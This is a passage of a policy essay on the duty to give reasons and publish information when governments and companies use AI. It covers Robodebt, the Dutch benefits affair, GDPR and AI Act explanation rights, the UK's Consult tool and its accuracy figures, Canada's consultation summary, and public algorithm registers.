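Repeating an audit over time can reveal unannounced changes. Fortune (2025) reports that during the 2024 American election campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. If a new instruction changed a model's answers on one topic overnight, records like these would show the change even if each answer seemed sensible. Few newsrooms could afford to do this, and probably nobody does it for a local referendum.

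### The case against publishing more

Companies have reasons to keep some of what shapes a chatbot's answers secret. A campaign that knew exactly how an assistant ranks pages could write pages to suit it. This risk is serious because research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that hostile actors can influence chatbots on subjects with few reliable sources. A published list of filtered phrases would also help people evade the filter. Independent auditors could examine such details in confidence.

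The same argument is weaker for system prompts. People have long tricked chatbots into revealing them, so secrecy keeps out ordinary readers more than determined manipulators. Prompts are also not obviously valuable trade secrets. A competitor could profit from model weights and training data, which are expensive to produce, but would gain little from learning how an assistant is supposed to handle a question about immigration. A company could therefore publish its political instructions and keep the rest secret.

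A more practical objection is that voters won't read any of it. When OpenAI released a longer Model Spec in 2025, Joanne Jang, who worked on it, feared that "not many people may have time" to take in its nuances, according to Techyes.

Most voters don't read party accounts or court judgments, but they still benefit when journalists do. Similarly, Mowshowitz published his comparison of the two Model Specs five days after OpenAI released the new one, so people could learn what had changed without reading the specs themselves. O'Neill's case for intermediaries also applies here.

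However, intermediaries need something to check the documents against. A reporter who has only the published prompt can describe what the company claims to tell its assistant. With a dated log of changes and affordable access to the product that voters use, the reporter could also test whether the assistant's answers changed as expected after logged changes, and whether they ever changed without a logged change.

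## What reasons must a government give when it has used AI?

Public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions, whereas companies can mostly choose how much to reveal about their chatbots. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has long required them to state the facts and rules that led to a decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on EU institutions, and German law requires the main factual and legal grounds for most written decisions. English law has no general duty, but many statutes require reasons, and courts often require them where fairness demands it.

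The duty to give reasons is strongest when an authority decides something about a particular person, such as whether to pay a benefit. It is much weaker for general policy, where governments increasingly use AI to summarise evidence, sort public comments and draft documents.

### Why "the system said so" is not a reason

Suppose the congestion charge passes, and a resident with a disability applies for an exemption. The city replies, "Our system assessed your application as ineligible." This gives her nothing to dispute. If the city had written, "Exemptions are for people who live inside the zone, and our records give an address outside it", she could prove that she moved into the zone in March.

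The duty to give reasons also forces officials to find a lawful ground before they refuse an applicant, and a judge can then check that ground. An applicant who understands a decision may also accept it more readily, even if she loses. A letter that names only the AI system doesn't help her appeal or help a judge check the decision, and it probably does little to help her accept the result.

Courts generally want the grounds on which the authority acted, so the explanation has to give those grounds accurately, and plausible reasons invented afterwards aren't enough.

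### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme relied on a flawed calculation rather than AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, had a yearly income of A$26,000. Robodebt treated this as A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looked as if the person had hidden income while on benefits.

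The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. It sent letters asking them to explain a discrepancy but did not make clear that the averaging had created it. Many therefore searched for years-old payslips when they could have objected to the method. An official could have explained the method in one sentence, so technical complexity did not cause the failure. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

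In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials doing the checks couldn't see why the model had given an application a high score, so they couldn't have explained it to the parents. Some parents who asked for their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh rules and officials' own decisions caused much of the harm, but the lack of explanations made it harder for parents to prove their innocence.

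### What the law requires for decisions about a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she might not be able to pay. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, this information suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of what the phone company had learned.

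The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a short and understandable form. The word "actually" means, in effect, that the explanation must be faithful. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. A system's owner must explain it even if it is complex.

The judges also suggested a fairly simple way to comply, by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a contrastive explanation, the kind Miller found people usually want. The city might write to the resident: "We refused because you declared an income of €31,000. We would have granted the exemption if it had been below €28,000." She can check the figure, and an auditor can rerun the system to see whether the statement is true.

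Such a statement doesn't show that the €28,000 limit is lawful or sensible. The city might also prefer to mention only her income, even if a different postcode would have changed the result too. A court that wants to detect discrimination therefore needs to know about the other factors.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to give the customer much more, including the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give her all of this, so people may receive an explanation that they can understand but can't verify themselves.

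The Court was stricter about secrecy. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court said Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access if a trade secret was at stake. The ruling concerned a private company, but public authorities are also subject to the GDPR and often buy their systems from companies, so a city can't refuse to explain a decision just because its supplier calls the method confidential.

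The right covers only decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An authority could try to avoid it by having an official approve each result. The Court had already made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a score counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. If an official approves every recommended refusal in ten seconds, the right would probably still apply.

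Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions, because it applies even when an official makes the final choice. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that a person affected by the decision can ask the deployer, here the public authority, what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, migration and access to essential services, but not to safety systems for infrastructure such as roads and water.

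It is less clear when people can start using this right. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its start date still seems to be 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the supplier's duty to give deployers the information they would need to explain a decision. Until a court rules on this, people will probably struggle to enforce Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

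| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those a system makes alone, or nearly alone | Those that rely on a high-risk system, even if an official decides |
| What must the authority explain? | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | What role the AI played and the main elements of the decision |
| Can people use it now? | Yes | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |

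### When AI helps to make policy

Neither right helps a resident who wants to know why the city introduced the charge at all. That policy affects everyone, and the people responsible for it answer mainly to voters. AI mistakes can still distort policy, as the invented references in Deloitte's report to the Australian government showed.

The best-documented use of AI in policymaking is the analysis of public consultations, in which a government publishes a proposal and invites comments. British courts require a public body that consults to consider the responses conscientiously. A body may not meet this requirement if software reads most of them.

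The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, has developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. A language model drafts a list of themes from all the answers to a question, and officials edit and approve the list. The model then tags each answer with one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each one occurs.

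DSIT, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that the tool also rewords themes to remove any sign of agreement or disagreement. In a consultation on the congestion charge, the theme "cost" might include people who think the charge is too high, people who think it is too low, and people who think it would cost too much to collect. The tool classifies agreement separately, but a count of the theme alone wouldn't show how many people held each view.

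Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed the tags. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's tags that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds):

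F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose tags the reviewer left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| F1 score, Consult compared with a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| F1 score, two reviewers compared with each other | Not measured | 0.710 |
| Median time to review an answer | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
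| Answers for which a reviewer chose "Other" or "None of the above" | 14% | 4.5% |

Reviewers saw Consult's tags before editing them, so the tool's score of 0.816 for agreement with reviewers partly measures how willing they were to change the tags. If a reviewer had pressed "save" without reading anything, Consult would have scored a perfect 1. The Incubator concludes that Consult's tags were closer to reviewers' than reviewers' were to each other, since reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.710. But this comparison can't show that the tool is as accurate as a person who tags without seeing its suggestions first.

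An earlier and much smaller test seems to have avoided this problem. DSIT reports that two policy advisers and Consult each sorted the same answers into themes, and a senior adviser decided which themes were right. Consult agreed with the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The tool did somewhat worse than the advisers, but the gap is small for a task on which the two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

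The results for a campaign against the benefit changes are harder to interpret. When two people reviewed each answer submitted through the campaign's website, Consult's F1 scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. In a second round with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The increase could be due to better themes or less careful reviewing.

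Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and that reviewers' corrections hardly changed that order. Themes mostly moved by about one place or less, but the top two swapped places in the question they chose as an illustration. Consult counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for the other, and the reviewers corrected these counts to 250 and 329. A minister who relied on the uncorrected counts would have named the wrong concern as the most common.

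AI should be judged against what governments did before, which was far from perfect. In the earlier test, people left out answers or put tags in the wrong place about 2.5% of the time. Teams usually draw up their themes from a sample of the answers, while Consult uses all of them. On the benefits consultation, it performed equally well for people with and without a disability. The Incubator for AI says in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that the old method costs up to £100,000 per consultation and takes several months. Officials who get the results sooner have more time to think about them.

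Most of the evidence so far comes from consultations in which people checked the tags. The UK government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Officials will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. By September 2026, the government was testing the tool on a few live consultations. The government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for making it available across government. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about whether officials will have properly read and considered every response.

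### What a count of 600 means

Suppose the city receives 2,000 responses about the congestion charge, and a tool like Consult tags 600 of them as "cost". The city might announce that 600 people, or 30%, raised cost. If 90% of the tags are right, only 540 of those people did. But if the tool finds only 75% of the responses that mention cost, the true number is 540 / 0.75, or 720, and the city has undercounted by 120 people.

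Errors can differ between themes, so they can also change the order. The figures for air quality below are likewise invented.

| | Cost | Air quality |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with this tag | 600 | 640 |
| Tags that are right | 90% (540) | 80% (512) |
| Share of the true cases that the tool finds | 75% | 90% |
| People who raised the subject | 720 | About 570 |

The tool puts air quality first, although many more people wrote about cost. Its F1 score for cost is 0.82, almost the same as Consult's 0.816 on disability benefits. The Incubator averages the scores for individual answers, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a tool can score this well and still make errors of this size. Real reviewers also corrected Consult mostly in the same direction, adding 19,047 tags and removing 6,498 on disability benefits.

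The city can measure the undercount only if officials also read responses that the tool did not tag. Suppose they read 200 of the 600 tagged responses and 200 of the other 1,400, all picked at random. They would find about 20 wrong tags in the first group and about 26 missed cases in the second. They could then estimate the true number at 720, with a margin of error of about 65. Reading all 600 tagged responses would take longer than reading these 400 and would reveal none of the missed cases.

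The minister or mayor could then publish a summary such as this:

> An AI tool sorted the 2,000 responses into themes that officials had approved. It tagged 600 as about cost. Officials read 400 responses to measure the tool's mistakes, and from that check we estimate that about 720 people (36%) mentioned cost, give or take 65. People chose whether to respond, so this doesn't show what the whole city thinks. You can read the responses online, without personal details. Our answers to the main arguments begin on page 9.

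The last sentence matters most, because the city still has to explain why it kept the charge at €5 despite the complaints about cost, and a count doesn't explain that. Since a consultation isn't a vote, one response could also deserve more weight than the 720. For example, the ambulance service might point out that traffic moving to the ring road would delay emergency calls. Officials could easily overlook that response if a tool filed it under "traffic". In the disability benefits evaluation, 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, fitted none of the themes. Officials should read such answers first.

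### Canada's summary of its own consultation

Canada has shown what the public can learn when a government publishes the material behind an AI-assisted summary. In October 2025, its industry department, ISED, asked the public about a new national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from 11,300 people. A group of experts also submitted 32 reports. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) names the four language models the department used to find common themes, states that people checked the results, and calls the outcome "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

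The law professor Michael Geist disagreed. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the experts' reports and compared the results with the government's summary. He found that some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow companies down and put Canadian ones at a disadvantage. The government's summary presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared, and it left out the experts' criticism of the government's own slowness.

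Geist's comparison can't show whether the models or the officials softened the reports. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since Geist asked his chatbots for areas of disagreement while ISED's models looked for common themes, which naturally turns up more consensus. A government should therefore publish the instructions it gave the model, and ask the model for the main disagreements as well.

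Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, notes that people also put a favourable spin on consultations, but she worries that describing a technical process makes the result look more objective than it is. For example, ISED reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses, but as with the 600 tags, readers would also need to know how many relevant responses the models missed. Some of the summary's wording came directly from the models, according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. In the EU, such text would not have to be labelled if an official had properly reviewed it, so readers might never learn that a model wrote it.

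Scassa gives ISED credit for publishing its methods, the experts' reports and the raw survey data, because this let critics check the summary without first making a freedom of information request. If ISED had published only the summary, Geist could not have made his comparison.

People also need to know about the AI before they respond to a consultation. Planners in Greater Cambridge let respondents opt out of having AI summarise their comments on a local plan. MHCLG Digital (2026) reports that about 5% did, and officials analysed those responses by hand. The opt-out added little work and may have encouraged some people who distrust AI to respond.

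### Public registers of algorithms

Residents can look in a public register to see which systems the government uses. The UK's register has at least 125 records. A record names the team and the senior official responsible for a tool, describes its purpose, underlying model, test results and risks, and explains how people can appeal. By the end of 2025, central government departments had published records for every tool they had identified earlier that year as needing one.

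DSIT's record for Consult is useful to journalists because it covers the tool's weaknesses. It includes the test in which the tool did worse than the two advisers, and a warning that the model's decisions are "opaque, making it difficult to explain how it arrived at its conclusions".

But DSIT published the record on 14 May 2025 and lists no updates since. It still describes Consult as "pre-deployment" with a few test users, although Makinson and colleagues had finished testing the tool on a live consultation two months before the record appeared. It also omits the later results on disability benefits. The research foundation Nesta refers people to this record for the latest technical details of Consult. A register needs someone to update it whenever a tool changes, and it should show the date of each change.

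The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, partly in response to the benefits affair. It has hundreds of entries, but publication has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations hadn't assessed the risks. Some of the systems were experiments or served only internal tasks, so not every missing entry kept citizens from learning about a system that affected them. Still, someone who finds no entry for a system can't conclude that the government doesn't use it.

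Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or contain little useful information.

Like other technical disclosures, registers mainly help journalists, researchers, opposition politicians and lawyers. The resident whose exemption the city refused would have little reason to browse one, and a general record couldn't show why she was refused. A link to the record in her refusal letter would at least give her lawyer a starting point.

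### Do explanations make people accept decisions?

Governments hope that people will be more likely to accept automated decisions if they understand them. In survey experiments published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested this with two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised people's trust more than letting outsiders inspect the algorithm. But the effects differed between the two scenarios, so a government can't assume they will hold for every kind of decision.

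Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses* describes 18 discussion sessions with 144 people in 2025. Participants watched short videos about AI and Consult, a tool for analysing consultation responses, and discussed its benefits and risks. The share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. By the end, 60% felt positive about Consult, but only 42% were comfortable with its level of risk, and 85% thought human oversight was necessary. More than three quarters still worried that someone could manipulate the model, for example by submitting responses written to mislead it.

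Nesta had no comparison group, so the rise may come partly from people enjoying the discussion and feeling heard. Participants also judged Consult by the videos describing it, not by its tags, so they might have been just as positive about a tool that worked badly but was described equally well.

Even an empty reason can persuade people when little is at stake. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the person said only "because I have to make copies". For a larger job, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. Although waiting for a photocopier differs from applying for a benefit, the results suggest that a vague letter might persuade someone with a small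 parking fine but not someone who has lost their income.

The greater danger is that a good explanation will lead people to accept a bad decision, as explanations led people to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. An authority that judges its letters by how few people appeal would have a reason to make the letters persuasive instead of informative.

Suppose the city wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants for an exemption, and tries three kinds of letter. The numbers are invented.

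| Letter | Rightly refused people who appeal | Wrongly refused people who appeal | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our system assessed you as ineligible" | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 200 |
| A friendly account of how carefully the system works | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 100 |
| The address, income and rule behind the refusal | 45 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 105 |

The last two letters produce almost the same number of appeals, so they might score equally in a survey of acceptance. But six times as many wrongly refused people appeal after the letter with the specific facts, because they can see which fact is wrong. To find out whether its explanations work, a city would have to recheck a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not, and count how many of the wrongly refused people had appealed.
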